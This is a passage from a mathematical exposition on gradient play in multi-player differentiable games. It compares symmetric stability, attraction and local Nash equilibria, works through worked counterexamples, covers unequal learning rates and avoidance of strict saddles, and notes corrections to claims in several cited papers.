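so every step brings the players closer if α < 2σ/L², where L is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector. For [[1, 10], [−10, 1]], this gives 2/101 again.

If S has a negative eigenvalue, the distance grows at first from some starting points, even if the fixed point is attracting. For J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]], play that starts at (1, −1) follows

x = (1 + 4t)e^(−t), y = −e^(−t).

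The distance from the origin rises from 1.41 to about 1.95 at t = 0.68, returns to its initial value at about t = 1.73, and then decays to zero. At first, player 2's displacement y pushes x outwards faster than player 1's own curvature pulls it back, but this push weakens as y decays.

The growth can be much larger. If we replace the 4 with 100, both eigenvalues are still 1, but when play starts at (0, −1), its distance from the fixed point grows from 1 to about 37 by t = 1. In a game with higher-order terms, growth like this could take the players out of the region where the linearisation is a good approximation. We can't detect this growth from the eigenvalues of J alone, so it is worth computing S as well, even if we only care about convergence.

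### Unequal learning rates

Suppose player 2 learns τ times as fast as player 1. This multiplies player 2's rows of J by τ. More generally, let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the players' relative learning rates, all positive. The update becomes w ← w − αΛξ(w), and the eigenvalues to check are those of ΛJ.

If S is positive definite, play converges for every choice of Λ, provided that α is small enough. To see this, multiply ΛJ by Λ^(−½) on the left and Λ^½ on the right. This gives Λ^½JΛ^½, which has the same eigenvalues. Its symmetric part is Λ^½SΛ^½, and since

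uᵀΛ^½SΛ^½u = (Λ^½u)ᵀS(Λ^½u) > 0

for every nonzero u, it is positive definite. All its eigenvalues therefore have positive real parts.

An attracting point where S is indefinite has no such guarantee. With J = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]], the trace is 2 and the determinant is 1, so both eigenvalues are 1 and the origin attracts play at equal rates. If player 2 learns four times as fast,

ΛJ = [[3, 2], [−8, −4]],

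whose trace is −1 and determinant 4. The eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 1.94i, and the origin repels play. The change happens at τ = 3, where the trace 3 − τ reaches zero. Player 2's own curvature is negative, so the faster player 2 learns, the more that curvature counts against player 1's.

For one-parameter players with J = [[a, b], [c, d]], the determinant of ΛJ is τ(ad − bc) and the trace is a + τd, so only the trace can change sign with τ. Chasnov and colleagues concluded that an attracting Nash equilibrium remains attracting at every ratio, while an attracting point that is not a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio. The second conclusion needs an exception because their proof assumes that one player's own curvature is positive and the other's is negative, but a player who could do better by moving alone may have zero curvature. For example, the game with losses x³/3 − xy and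 y²/2 + xy has J = [[0, −1], [1, 1]] at the origin, so the trace and determinant of ΛJ are both τ. The origin is therefore attracting at every ratio, although it is not a local Nash equilibrium.

With more parameters, even a Nash equilibrium can lose its attraction, as Chasnov and colleagues note. Let player 1 control x₁ and x₂ and player 2 control y, with

J = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 4, 3], [−2, 3, 1]].

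Each player's loss curves upward in every direction of that player's own parameters. The players' interests conflict over x₁ and coincide over x₂. When both players learn at the same rate, the complex pair of eigenvalues has a real part of about 0.18. When player 2 learns four times as fast as player 1, the real part falls to about −0.05, and gradient descent spirals away from the point.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in a companion paper of the same title, prove that an equilibrium with positive definite own-curvature blocks then attracts play at every ratio of learning rates. The similarity argument gives the same result, because the interaction terms cancel in S and leave only those blocks. In a potential game, J is symmetric, so Λ^½JΛ^½ is too, and the two have the same numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. A point that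 attracts play at equal rates therefore does so at any rates, and a strict saddle remains a strict saddle, contrary to a remark in the same companion paper that Nash equilibria of potential games are not robust to changes in learning rates in general.

Unequal rates may also affect the speed of convergence. In a zero-sum game with strong rotation, Chasnov and colleagues fixed player 1's rate at 0.001 and found that play converged fastest when player 2's rate was about 28 times as high. That comparison is biased towards unequal rates, because play can converge in this game at rates far above 0.001. With both rates at 0.2, the distance to the point would eventually shrink by at least 2.5% per step, compared with at most 0.7% in their fastest setting.

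### Rescaling losses and Rosen's weights

Multiplying player i's loss by a positive constant multiplies player i's rows of J by that constant, just as changing player i's learning rate would. That is why dividing ℓ₁ by 5 made the origin strictly symmetric stable in the game with J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]]. Multiplying ℓ₁ by any positive r below ¼ has the same effect, because the determinant of S becomes r − 4r², which is positive for those values of r.

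Rosen's results avoid this dependence on units, since they need only one suitable set of positive weights for the players. Let R be the diagonal matrix that repeats each player's weight once for each of their parameters. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) states Rosen's second-order test for payoffs, and changing the signs turns it into the requirement that

RJ + JᵀR

be positive definite at every w.

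At a single fixed point, the same requirement implies that the point attracts play at every ratio of learning rates, because ΛJ = (ΛR⁻¹)(RJ), and the similarity argument applies to RJ in place of J. It also implies that the weighted squared distance zᵀRz always decreases under gradient play with equal rates. For example, with J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]] and a start at (1, −1), x² + y² rises before it falls, but x²/8 + y² falls throughout.

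For two players with one parameter each, suitable weights exist exactly when a and d are positive and ad > bc. The weighted matrix is positive definite if a and d are positive and

r₁r₂ad > ¼(r₁b + r₂c)².

If b and c have opposite signs, some choice of weights makes the right-hand side zero. If they have the same sign, choosing r₁b = r₂c reduces it to r₁r₂bc, and if only one is zero, a small enough weight on the other one's row suffices. So for these players, the points that pass the weighted test are exactly the attracting points with positive own curvatures. No weights work for the three-parameter game above, because weights that did would make the point attracting at every ratio, and it isn't.

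A standard model of competing firms shows how much the weights can matter. In a Cournot game, N firms choose quantities xᵢ, and the price falls linearly, by bᵢ for each unit that firm i supplies. When each firm's loss is minus its profit, J has 2bᵢ on the diagonal and bⱼ in row i and column j elsewhere. S is then positive definite exactly when

(Σbᵢ)(Σ1/bᵢ) < (N + 2)².

*Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) reports that 65% to 75% of games with 2 to 100 firms pass this test when the coefficients are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Those figures appear to be wrong. A two-firm game fails only if one coefficient is more than about 13.9 times the other, so about 93% of two-firm games pass with uniform draws. Almost no games with many firms pass, because a few tiny coefficients make Σ1/bᵢ too large.

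If we weight each firm by its own bᵢ, the entries of RJ are 2bᵢ² on the diagonal and bᵢbⱼ elsewhere. This matrix is symmetric and positive definite whatever the coefficients are, so all these games pass Rosen's test, including those that fail it without weights.

### Monotonicity and variational stability

Work on learning in games often states these conditions without second derivatives. The simultaneous gradient ξ is strongly monotone near w* if, for some μ > 0,

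(ξ(w) − ξ(w′))ᵀ(w − w′) ≥ μ‖w − w′‖²

for all w and w′ in a neighbourhood of w*. The left-hand side is an average of uᵀSu along the line between the two points, where u = w − w′. Local strong monotonicity therefore holds exactly when S is positive definite at w*.

Mertikopoulos and Zhou introduced a weaker condition that compares each point only with w*. In terms of losses, an unconstrained fixed point w* is variationally stable if

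ξ(w)ᵀ(w − w*) > 0

for every other w in some neighbourhood. Under dw/dt = −ξ(w), the left-hand side is the rate at which half the squared distance from w* falls. So variational stability means that the players get closer to w* at every moment, from every nearby start.

If S is positive definite at w*, then w* is variationally stable, but a point can be variationally stable even if S is not positive definite there. For example, the single loss x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but its gradient points away from the minimum everywhere else, so descent moves toward it. Global variational stability is also weaker than global monotonicity. The loss ln(1 + x²) has slope 2x/(1 + x²), which has the same sign as x everywhere, so its minimum is globally variationally stable. But the slope decreases as x increases when |x| > 1, so the gradient is not monotone.

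The condition is useful because it can still be used to prove convergence when gradients are noisy. Mertikopoulos and Zhou studied a family of methods, including a form of projected gradient descent, in which players see only noisy estimates of their gradients and take ever smaller steps. They proved that play converges to a globally variationally stable point with probability 1, and to a locally stable one with high probability if it starts nearby.

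They also showed that in games with finitely many actions, where players choose the probability of each action, the variationally stable points are the strict Nash equilibria, at which any player who changes strategy alone does worse. This excludes equilibria at which players randomise, such as the one in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) extends the result to games in which one player sends a message and another responds. It also shows that the inequality holds within a radius of δ/(2L) around the equilibrium, where δ measures how strict the equilibrium is and L measures how quickly the gradients vary.

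*Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) uses "variationally stable" in a looser sense that covers every convex-concave zero-sum game, including the game with losses xy and −xy. In that game, ξ(w)ᵀw is zero everywhere and gradient play spirals outwards, so a guarantee for plain gradient play needs the strict inequality.

Mazumdar and colleagues state that attracting points with positive definite own-curvature blocks are variationally stable. This is false for the ordinary distance. If J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]], play that starts at any small multiple of (1, −1) first moves away from the origin. Weighting each player's part of the distance fixes this example but not the three-parameter game. A classical theorem of Lyapunov guarantees that any attracting point has a positive definite matrix P for which zᵀPz always decreases under the linearised dynamics. In the three-parameter game, P must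 contain cross terms between the two players' parameters, because without them the point would attract play at every ratio of learning rates, which it does not.

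## Checking whether the point is a local Nash equilibrium

A fixed point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when each player i is at a local minimum of their own loss as a function of wᵢ, with the other players' parameters held fixed. We can therefore check the condition one player at a time. Convergence of gradient play to the point depends on the whole Jacobian J, because all the players move together.

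### The test, player by player

In the formal definition that Ratliff and colleagues use, w* is a local Nash equilibrium if each player i has a neighbourhood Uᵢ of wᵢ* such that

ℓᵢ(wᵢ, w₋ᵢ*) ≥ ℓᵢ(w*) for every wᵢ in Uᵢ,

where w₋ᵢ* stands for the other players' parameters at the point. The equilibrium is strict if the inequality is strict for every wᵢ other than wᵢ*, and global if it holds for all possible wᵢ.

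Let Hᵢ be player i's own-curvature block at w*. The test has three steps for each player:

1. Check that the player's own gradient ∇ᵢℓᵢ is zero. If it isn't, a small step downhill lowers the loss, and the point is not a Nash equilibrium.
2. Find the eigenvalues of Hᵢ. If one is negative, the player can do better by moving along its eigenvector, and again the point is not a Nash equilibrium. If all are positive, the player passes.
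3. If Hᵢ has a zero eigenvalue but no negative one, look at higher derivatives or at the loss itself.

Any player who fails rules the point out, and confirming it requires every player to pass. The second step works because, when player i's own gradient is zero, changing only that player's parameters by a small z changes their loss by approximately ½zᵀHᵢz. Every Hᵢ must therefore be positive semidefinite at a local Nash equilibrium, and it is sufficient for all of them to be positive definite.

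Ratliff and colleagues proved that every differential Nash equilibrium, where every block Hᵢ is positive definite, is a strict local Nash equilibrium. The converse fails even with one player, since x⁴ has a strict minimum at 0, where its second derivative is zero.

The test does not use the interaction blocks of J. Multiplying a player's loss by a positive constant can change the signs of S's eigenvalues, and changing a learning rate can change whether nearby play converges to the point, but neither changes the test's result. The test assumes that each player can change their parameters in every direction. If the parameters are probabilities, an equilibrium may lie on the boundary, where a player's gradient need not be zero.

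### When an own-curvature block is singular

For a player with one parameter, the first nonzero derivative of their loss with respect to that parameter usually determines whether they pass. If its order is odd, the loss falls on one side of the point and the player fails. If its order is even, the player passes when it is positive and fails when it is negative. The definition of a differentiable game guarantees only the first two derivatives, so higher ones may not exist. A player whose loss doesn't vary with their own parameter also passes, but the equilibrium is then not strict. This is true of both players at the origin of the game with losses xy and −xy.

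With several parameters, checking the flat directions separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose player 1 controls u and v and, with the others held fixed, has the loss

(u − v²)(u − 2v²) = u² − 3uv² + 2v⁴.

The block at the origin is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], so the only flat direction is the v-axis, along which the loss is 2v⁴ and rises. Near the origin, the loss also rises along every other straight line through it. But on the curve u = 3v²/2 the loss is −v⁴/4, so player 1 can lower its loss by moving along that curve. A reliable method is to minimise over the directions with positive curvature first, then check whether the remaining function has a minimum at the point. Here the best u for a given v is 3v²/2, which leaves −v⁴/4, and this has a maximum at zero.

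### Which equilibria survive small changes

A differential Nash equilibrium need not be isolated. In Betty and Sue's heating game, every point with x = y is a differential Nash equilibrium, and J is singular at all of them. Adding εx to Betty's loss removes every equilibrium for any nonzero ε, however small, because the gradients x − y + ε and y − x cannot both be zero.

Ratliff and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if J is invertible, in which case they call the equilibrium non-degenerate. Such an equilibrium is isolated. If the losses and their first two derivatives change by a small enough amount, the new game has exactly one equilibrium near w*, and it is also a non-degenerate differential Nash equilibrium.

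By the implicit function theorem, if the simultaneous gradient changes from ξ to ξ + sη, where s is small, the equilibrium moves by about −sJ⁻¹η(w*). This shift can be large when J is nearly singular. For example, suppose Betty's coupling constant is 0.99 instead of 1, so that her loss is x²/2 − 0.99xy and the origin is the only equilibrium. Adding 0.01x to that loss moves the equilibrium to (−1, −1).

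Ratliff and colleagues also considered a planner who wants both rooms at temperature τ and adds (a/2)(x − τ)² to Betty's loss and (a/2)(y − τ)² to Sue's. The eigenvalues of J become a and 2 + a. If a is positive, (τ, τ) is the only equilibrium, and gradient play converges to it. If a is between −1 and 0, the point is still a differential Nash equilibrium because each player's own curvature, 1 + a, is positive, but it is a strict saddle because the eigenvalue a is negative. A planner therefore has to check J as well as the players' incentives.

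Local Nash equilibria are usually non-degenerate. Ratliff and colleagues report that, in an open and dense set of games, every local Nash equilibrium is a non-degenerate differential Nash equilibrium. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change to the losses can bring any game into the set, and "open" means that any further change, if small enough, keeps it there. Counting equations suggests why degeneracy is rare. With d parameters, a fixed point solves d equations in d unknowns. Requiring an own-curvature block or J to be singular adds another equation, and d + 1 equations in d unknowns typically have no solution.

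That result allows a negligible set of exceptions, which could include every zero-sum game. In *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*, Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) showed that it also holds for typical two-player zero-sum games, where the losses are f and −f. The fixed points of such a game are the critical points of f, and J is the Hessian of f with the signs of player 2's rows reversed. J is therefore invertible exactly when the Hessian is, and the Hessian of a typical f is invertible at every critical point.

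Mazumdar and Ratliff describe the exceptional games as a set of measure zero, but their theorem concerns open and dense sets, whose complements can have positive measure. So the theorem doesn't give the probability that a randomly drawn game is typical. Some useful families of games also consist entirely of exceptions. If each player's loss is linear in their own parameters, as in the game with losses xy and −xy, every own-curvature block is zero and no equilibrium is a differential Nash equilibrium.

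### Symmetric stable but not Nash

Letcher and colleagues give the losses

ℓ₁ = x³ + xy and ℓ₂ = −xy.

The simultaneous gradient is ξ = (3x² + y, −x), which is zero only at the origin. The Jacobian is

J = [[6x, 1], [−1, 0]],

which becomes [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] at the origin. Its determinant is 1 and its symmetric part is zero, so the origin is symmetric stable, though not strictly.

With x fixed at 0, player 2's loss is zero for every y, so player 2 passes the Nash test. With y fixed at 0, player 1's loss is x³, whose first nonzero derivative is the third, so player 1 fails and the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. For example, moving to x = −0.1 lowers player 1's loss from 0 to −0.001. Player 2's loss would then be 0.1y, which player 2 could reduce by lowering y, and once y fell below −0.01, player 1 would be worse off than at the start. The Nash test does not account for this response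 because it holds y fixed.

The game with losses xy and −xy has the same Jacobian at the origin, but in that game the origin is a Nash equilibrium, so no test that uses only J can distinguish the two cases.

The definition of stability that Balduzzi and colleagues used in 2018 applied to a neighbourhood of the point. It implied that each loss was convex in its player's own parameters near the point, so every stable point was a local Nash equilibrium. The origin of Letcher and colleagues' game is not stable under that definition, because player 1's own curvature, 6x, is negative when x is negative. The later definition constrains the curvature only at the point itself, so it allows a cubic term like x³.

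A small change to the losses can remove this kind of disagreement. If S is positive definite, so is every own-curvature block Hᵢ, because uᵀSu = uᵢᵀHᵢuᵢ for any vector u that is zero outside player i's block. A strictly symmetric stable point is therefore always a differential Nash equilibrium, and a non-degenerate one because J is invertible there. So a symmetric stable point can fail to be Nash only if S has a zero eigenvalue, which such a change can make positive or negative. In the counterexample, adding εx²/2 to player 1's loss makes the origin a Nash equilibrium for every positive ε. Subtracting it means S is no longer positive semidefinite, so the origin is no longer symmetric stable.

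Rosen's weighted condition also guarantees a differential Nash equilibrium. If RJ + JᵀR is positive definite for some positive player weights rᵢ, then so are its diagonal blocks, 2rᵢHᵢ.

### Nash but not symmetric stable

In the opposite counterexample, both players have the loss xy. The simultaneous gradient is (y, x), so the origin is again the only fixed point. J = S has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle and is not symmetric stable. It is still a global Nash equilibrium, because if only one player moves from the origin, both losses stay at zero. The players can lower their losses only by moving together, for example to (t, −t), where each has a loss of −t².

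Since both losses are flat at the origin, this equilibrium is neither strict nor differential, and it might look like another exception. It isn't, because a small positive curvature would make the equilibrium strict without making the origin symmetric stable. An example by Letcher, in the appendix to Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 paper, has much larger curvatures:

ℓ₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2 + 2xy.

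Here J = [[1, 2], [2, 1]]. Each player's loss has curvature 1 in that player's own variable, so the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium, but S has eigenvalues 3 and −1. J is invertible, and under small changes to the losses the equilibrium remains a differential Nash equilibrium and S keeps a negative eigenvalue. A joint move to (t, −t) with t ≠ 0 still lowers both players' losses, from 0 to t²/2 − 2t² = −3t²/2.

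### Zero-sum games and smooth markets

The disagreement in the last example comes from the off-diagonal entries of S. When these entries are zero, S is positive definite exactly when every own-curvature block is positive definite, so strict symmetric stability and differential Nash equilibrium are equivalent.

This happens in every two-player zero-sum game because the interaction blocks cancel in S. Mazumdar and Ratliff used the same cancellation to prove that every differential Nash equilibrium of such a game is attracting.

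The equivalence doesn't extend to all local Nash equilibria, although Balduzzi and colleagues' appendix states that every local Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is stable. Consider the losses x⁴ + x²y and −x⁴ − x²y, where player 1 controls x and player 2 controls y. The origin is a local Nash equilibrium because player 1's loss is x⁴ when y = 0 and player 2's loss is constant when x = 0, so neither can do better alone. But the second derivative of player 1's loss in x is 12x² + 2y, which is negative when x = 0 and y < 0, so every neighbourhood of the origin contains points where S is not positive semidefinite. The later definition of stability also excludes the origin, because J is the zero matrix there.

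Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Markets*, extended the idea to any number of players. In a smooth market, each player has a private term and a separate interaction with each other player, and whatever one side of an interaction gains, the other loses. Written as losses,

ℓᵢ(w) = fᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ), with gᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ) + gⱼᵢ(wⱼ, wᵢ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the other players. The model is firms that pay one another, so that one firm's expense is another's revenue. It also covers adversarial training, in which a neural network plays against one adversary for each training example, and each adversary tries to alter its example so as to raise the network's error.

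For two different players i and j, the (i, j) block of J is ∇ᵢⱼgᵢⱼ. The (j, i) block is ∇ⱼᵢgⱼᵢ, which equals −(∇ᵢⱼgᵢⱼ)ᵀ because the interaction terms gᵢⱼ and gⱼᵢ sum to zero. Each off-diagonal block of S is the average of one of these blocks and the transpose of the other, so it is zero. S is therefore block-diagonal for any number of players.

The cancellation must be pairwise; it isn't enough for all the losses to add up to zero. Adding a player with no parameters can make the game with J = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] zero-sum without changing S, so the origin is still a Nash equilibrium that is not symmetric stable.

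Balduzzi and colleagues state a theorem that the stable points of a smooth market are exactly its local Nash equilibria. They define stable points by the definiteness of S and local Nash equilibria by strict inequalities, but their proof assumes that strict inequalities imply definite own-curvature blocks. A market with one firm whose loss is x⁴ is a counterexample, because x = 0 is a strict minimum but S = 0 there. The theorem is correct for differential Nash equilibria.

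### Potential games

In a potential game, J is symmetric, so J = S, and a point is attracting only if this matrix is positive definite. Every attracting point is therefore strictly symmetric stable, which makes it a differential Nash equilibrium.

More generally, every local minimum of the potential φ is a local Nash equilibrium, even if the second derivatives of φ are zero there. When one player moves alone, that player's loss changes by exactly as much as φ does, so no player can lower their own loss with a small move away from the minimum.

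The converse fails because, in the earlier example from Vater and colleagues, the players' own curvatures are positive at a saddle of φ. Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of such games, in which both players have the loss (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y², with a and c positive and b² > ac. Whether players end up at such a point depends on the algorithm, and gradient play almost never converges to one.

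### Attracting points that are not Nash equilibria

Outside potential games, play can converge to a point that some player would prefer to leave. Mazumdar and colleagues construct such points in the quadratic family with J = [[a, b], [c, d]]. If a > 0 and d < 0, player 2 is at a maximum of their own loss at the origin, but the origin still attracts play if a + d > 0 and ad > bc. Because ad < 0, the second condition requires b and c to have opposite signs and a product larger in magnitude than ad. The players' interests must therefore conflict strongly enough to outweigh player 2's incentive to leave.

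The conflict can even be zero-sum. Let player 1 have the loss

f = (3/2)x² + 2xy + ½y²

and player 2 the loss −f. Then

J = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]],

the matrix that earlier illustrated unequal learning rates. Both eigenvalues are 1, so with equal rates and small steps, gradient play converges to the origin. But when x = 0, player 2's loss is −y²/2, which has its maximum at y = 0, so any move by player 2 alone lowers it. S is diagonal with entries 3 and −1, so the origin is not symmetric stable either.

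Player 1's response keeps player 2 from getting away. With very small steps, the players follow

dx/dt = −3x − 2y, dy/dt = 2x + y.

On its own, the y term in the second equation would move y away from zero. But when y is positive, player 1 moves towards their best response, x = −2y/3. If player 1 reached it immediately, y would change at the rate y − 4y/3 = −y/3 and so return to zero. Player 2's loss would have fallen if player 1 had stayed at x = 0, but at player 1's best response it is y²/6, which is higher than at the origin.

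Unlike symmetric stable non-Nash points, these points survive any small enough change to the game, because the conditions on a, b, c and d are strict inequalities. More than one player can also be able to lower their loss by changing their own parameters. If each player has a single parameter, at least one own curvature must be positive, because the trace of J is the sum of the own curvatures and an attracting point needs a positive trace. For the same reason, the players can't all be at maxima in every direction, however many parameters they have. But two players with two parameters each can play two copies of the game above at once, with the roles reversed in the second. The origin still attracts play, the game is still zero-sum, and each player now has a parameter whose change would lower their loss.

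Whether such a point attracts gradient play can also depend on the units of the parameters. Measuring y in units twice as large has the same effect as making player 2 learn four times as fast, so gradient play moves away from the origin. The change of units does not affect whether the origin is a local Nash equilibrium.

Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda (2026), in *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play*, raise this problem for games on manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the set of orientations of a rigid body. They point out that a gradient on a manifold depends on how distance is measured, and that the earliest stability conditions for gradient play there depended on the choice of coordinates. They also consider players who steer a shared state along directions that vary with the state. The usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, which holds the other players' parameters fixed, does not apply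 to these players, so the paper introduces "leafwise" Nash equilibria.

### The three verdicts compared

Symmetric stability, attraction and Nash equilibrium can occur in all eight combinations, and the table has an example of each. The three combinations in which a point is symmetric stable but fails at least one of the other two tests require S to have a zero eigenvalue. The other five can all persist under small changes to the losses. The table's results are for the origin unless it gives another point, and its results on attraction assume equal learning rates.

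| ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | J at the point | symmetric stable? | attracting? | local Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 + xy and y²/2 − xy | [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] | strictly | yes | differential |
| x³/3 − xy and y²/2 + xy | [[0, −1], [1, 1]] | yes, not strictly | yes | no |
| xy and −xy | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | yes, not strictly | no | yes, not strict |
| x³ + xy and −xy | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | yes, not strictly | no | no |
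| x²/2 + 4xy and y²/2 | [[1, 4], [0, 1]] | no | yes | differential |
| 3x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2 and its negative | [[3, 2], [−2, −1]] | no | yes | no |
| x²/2 + 2xy and y²/2 + 2xy | [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | no | no, strict saddle | differential |
| xy and xy | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | no | no, strict saddle | yes, not strict |
| x²/2 − xy and y²/2 − xy (Betty and Sue) | [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] | no, J is singular | no, one eigenvalue is 0 | differential, not isolated |
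| x³/3 − xy and y²/2 + xy, at (−1, 1) | [[−2, −1], [1, 1]] | no | no, strict saddle | no |

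## Why gradient descent misses strict saddles, including some Nash equilibria

Suppose that two players, one controlling x and the other y, share the loss

ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ = ½x² + 2xy + ½y².

The Jacobian, J = [[1, 2], [2, 1]], has eigenvalues 3 and −1. It is the same as in Letcher's example in the previous section, so the origin is again both a strict Nash equilibrium and a strict saddle.

With α = 0.1, each step of gradient play multiplies x + y by 0.7 and x − y by 1.1. The players therefore converge to the origin only if they start with x exactly equal to y. From any other start, |x − y| keeps growing, and a displacement of 0.001 along the repelling direction passes 1 after 73 steps. The starts with x = y form a line, which has measure zero in the plane, so a start drawn from any probability density has zero probability of landing on it.

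Missing this equilibrium can be good for both players. If we add ¼x⁴ + ¼y⁴ to the shared loss, the origin is still a strict Nash equilibrium and a strict saddle, but players who leave it can settle at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These points are also Nash equilibria, and the loss there is −½, compared with 0 at the origin.

### The argument for one loss

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent on a single loss almost never converges to a strict saddle. Let g(w) = w − α∇ℓ(w) be the update, and suppose that the Hessian H never stretches a vector by more than a factor L, and that α < 1/L. The proof has four steps:

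1. The update is invertible. If g(u) = g(v), then u − v = α(∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)), so ‖u − v‖ ≤ αL‖u − v‖. Since αL < 1, u and v must be the same point. The derivative of g, I − αH, is also invertible, because αH shortens every nonzero vector and so cannot leave one unchanged. It follows that the points which g sends into a set of measure zero also form a set of measure zero.
2. The saddle has an expanding direction. A negative eigenvalue λ of H gives I − αH the eigenvalue 1 − αλ, which is greater than 1 for every positive α.
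3. Play that stays near the saddle lies on a surface of lower dimension. By the stable manifold theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems, the saddle has a neighbourhood B and a smooth surface W such that any play that stays in B forever lies on W. The dimension of W is the number of eigenvalues of I − αH with absolute value at most 1. At least one eigenvalue is larger, so W has measure zero.
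4. The same is true of starts farther away. Play that converges to the saddle eventually enters B for good, so after some number of steps T it is on W. By step 1, the starts that reach W in T steps have measure zero for each T, and combining these sets for T = 0, 1, 2 and so on still gives a set of measure zero.

In the opening example, W is the line x = y, and step 4 adds no points to it. Step 4 does add points for the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which Lee and colleagues use as an illustration. This loss has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent can reach the saddle from outside the x-axis, although Lee and colleagues state that it cannot. The update for y is y ← (1 + α)y − αy³, which gives zero whenever y² = (1 + α)/α. With α = 0.1, points on the lines y ≈ ±3.32 reach the x-axis in one step and points on the lines y ≈ ±4.32 reach it in two. Infinitely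 many more such lines lie between these and y ≈ ±4.58. All these lines together have zero area, so the conclusion still holds.

The Hessian of that loss is unbounded, so no single L works everywhere. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) extended the theorem to such losses, provided that play stays in a suitable region. It also allowed strict saddles that are not isolated. There may be uncountably many of these, but countably many of the neighbourhoods B are always enough to cover them. The two groups then collaborated on *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017), which proved the result for any smooth update map whose derivative is invertible everywhere. The update need not follow the gradient of a function, so this version can also cover games.

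### The theorem for games

In a game, J replaces H. If J has an eigenvalue p + iq with p negative, the corresponding eigenvalue of I − αJ has real part 1 − αp, which is greater than 1, so the eigenvalue's absolute value is also greater than 1. The other steps are the same as before.

Mazumdar and colleagues state the theorem for players with different learning rates. They assume that J never stretches a vector by more than a factor L, that every player's rate is positive and below 1/L, and that the parameters range over an open convex set that gradient play never leaves, such as the whole space. They conclude that the set of starting points from which gradient play converges to a strict saddle has measure zero. So even players who start at a random point in an arbitrarily small ball around a strict-saddle equilibrium will almost surely fail to converge to it.

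With unequal rates, the theorem needs a correction. The proof assumes that a strict saddle of J always gives the update an expanding direction, but the update depends on ΛJ, where Λ contains the rates. Take the earlier game with three parameters and multiply player 2's loss by 4, so that

J = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 4, 3], [−8, 12, 4]].

This matrix has a complex pair of eigenvalues with real part −0.05, so the origin is a strict saddle. Yet if player 1 uses the rate 0.05 and player 2 uses 0.0125, both below 1/L, play converges to the origin from every starting point. The theorem is correct if "strict saddle" refers to the eigenvalues of ΛJ. Using ΛJ instead of J makes no difference when the rates are equal, or in potential games, where changing the rates does not change the signs of the eigenvalues.

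The theorem covers nearly all the differential Nash equilibria that are not attracting. At any differential Nash equilibrium the trace of J is positive, so some eigenvalue has a positive real part. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that if J is invertible, the equilibrium is either attracting or a strict saddle. But an invertible matrix can have purely imaginary eigenvalues, so there are borderline exceptions. For example, multiplying player 2's original loss by 20/7 instead of 4 gives J the eigenvalue pair ±2i.

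### Noisy gradients

Players often have to estimate their gradients from samples. Mazumdar and colleagues also give a theorem for this case, showing that players who share a shrinking step size converge to a strict saddle with probability zero under certain conditions. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, play must remain bounded, and the noise in the estimates must have mean zero and finite variance. The noise must also have at least some minimum average strength in every direction, so that the players cannot stay on the surface W. Since the noise now supplies the randomness, the players can start anywhere, even on W.

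The stated conditions are slightly too weak. The proof relies on a 1990 theorem by Pemantle, which also needs bounds on the size of the noise and on how fast the steps shrink. Mazumdar and colleagues require the minimum push only for each player separately, but the noise has to push in every joint direction. Suppose the players in the opening example start with x = y and always receive identical noise. Each of them is pushed in both directions, but x and y stay equal, so play converges to the saddle.

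### Larger and adaptive steps

*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) shows that the condition α < 1/L is stronger than necessary. It is enough for the derivative of the update to be invertible at almost every point. Some condition of this kind is needed. The paper gives the example of a loss that equals ½(x² − y²) within distance 1 of the origin and ½(x² + y²) beyond distance 2. With α = 1, a single step takes every point beyond distance 2 to the saddle at the origin.

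At any given point, only finitely many step sizes α make I − αH singular, because det(I − αH) is a polynomial in α that equals 1 when α = 0. Musat and Boumal deduce that, for almost every α, I − αH is invertible at almost every point, and gradient descent avoids strict saddles without any bound on the Hessian. They prove this for single losses, but the argument doesn't use the symmetry of H. We can therefore replace H with J and drop the bound L for almost every α in games where all the players use the same step size and their parameters can take any values.

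Their main result concerns a line search, which starts each step with a large step size and shrinks it until the loss falls enough. In their version, once the gradient is small, each search starts from the last step size used. If the method converges, the step size eventually stops changing, and the usual argument applies. A line search needs a single loss to test, so this result does not carry over directly to games that are not potential games.

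*Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers a method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. If the strict saddles are nondegenerate, the method avoids them for almost every combination of starting point and random choices. In a potential game where each player has one parameter, the method is equivalent to one randomly chosen player taking a gradient step at a time.

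### How common such equilibria are

Mazumdar and colleagues looked for strict-saddle equilibria in linear-quadratic games, a standard test case in control theory. Two players steer a shared state z, a vector of two numbers, which changes according to

z(t + 1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t).

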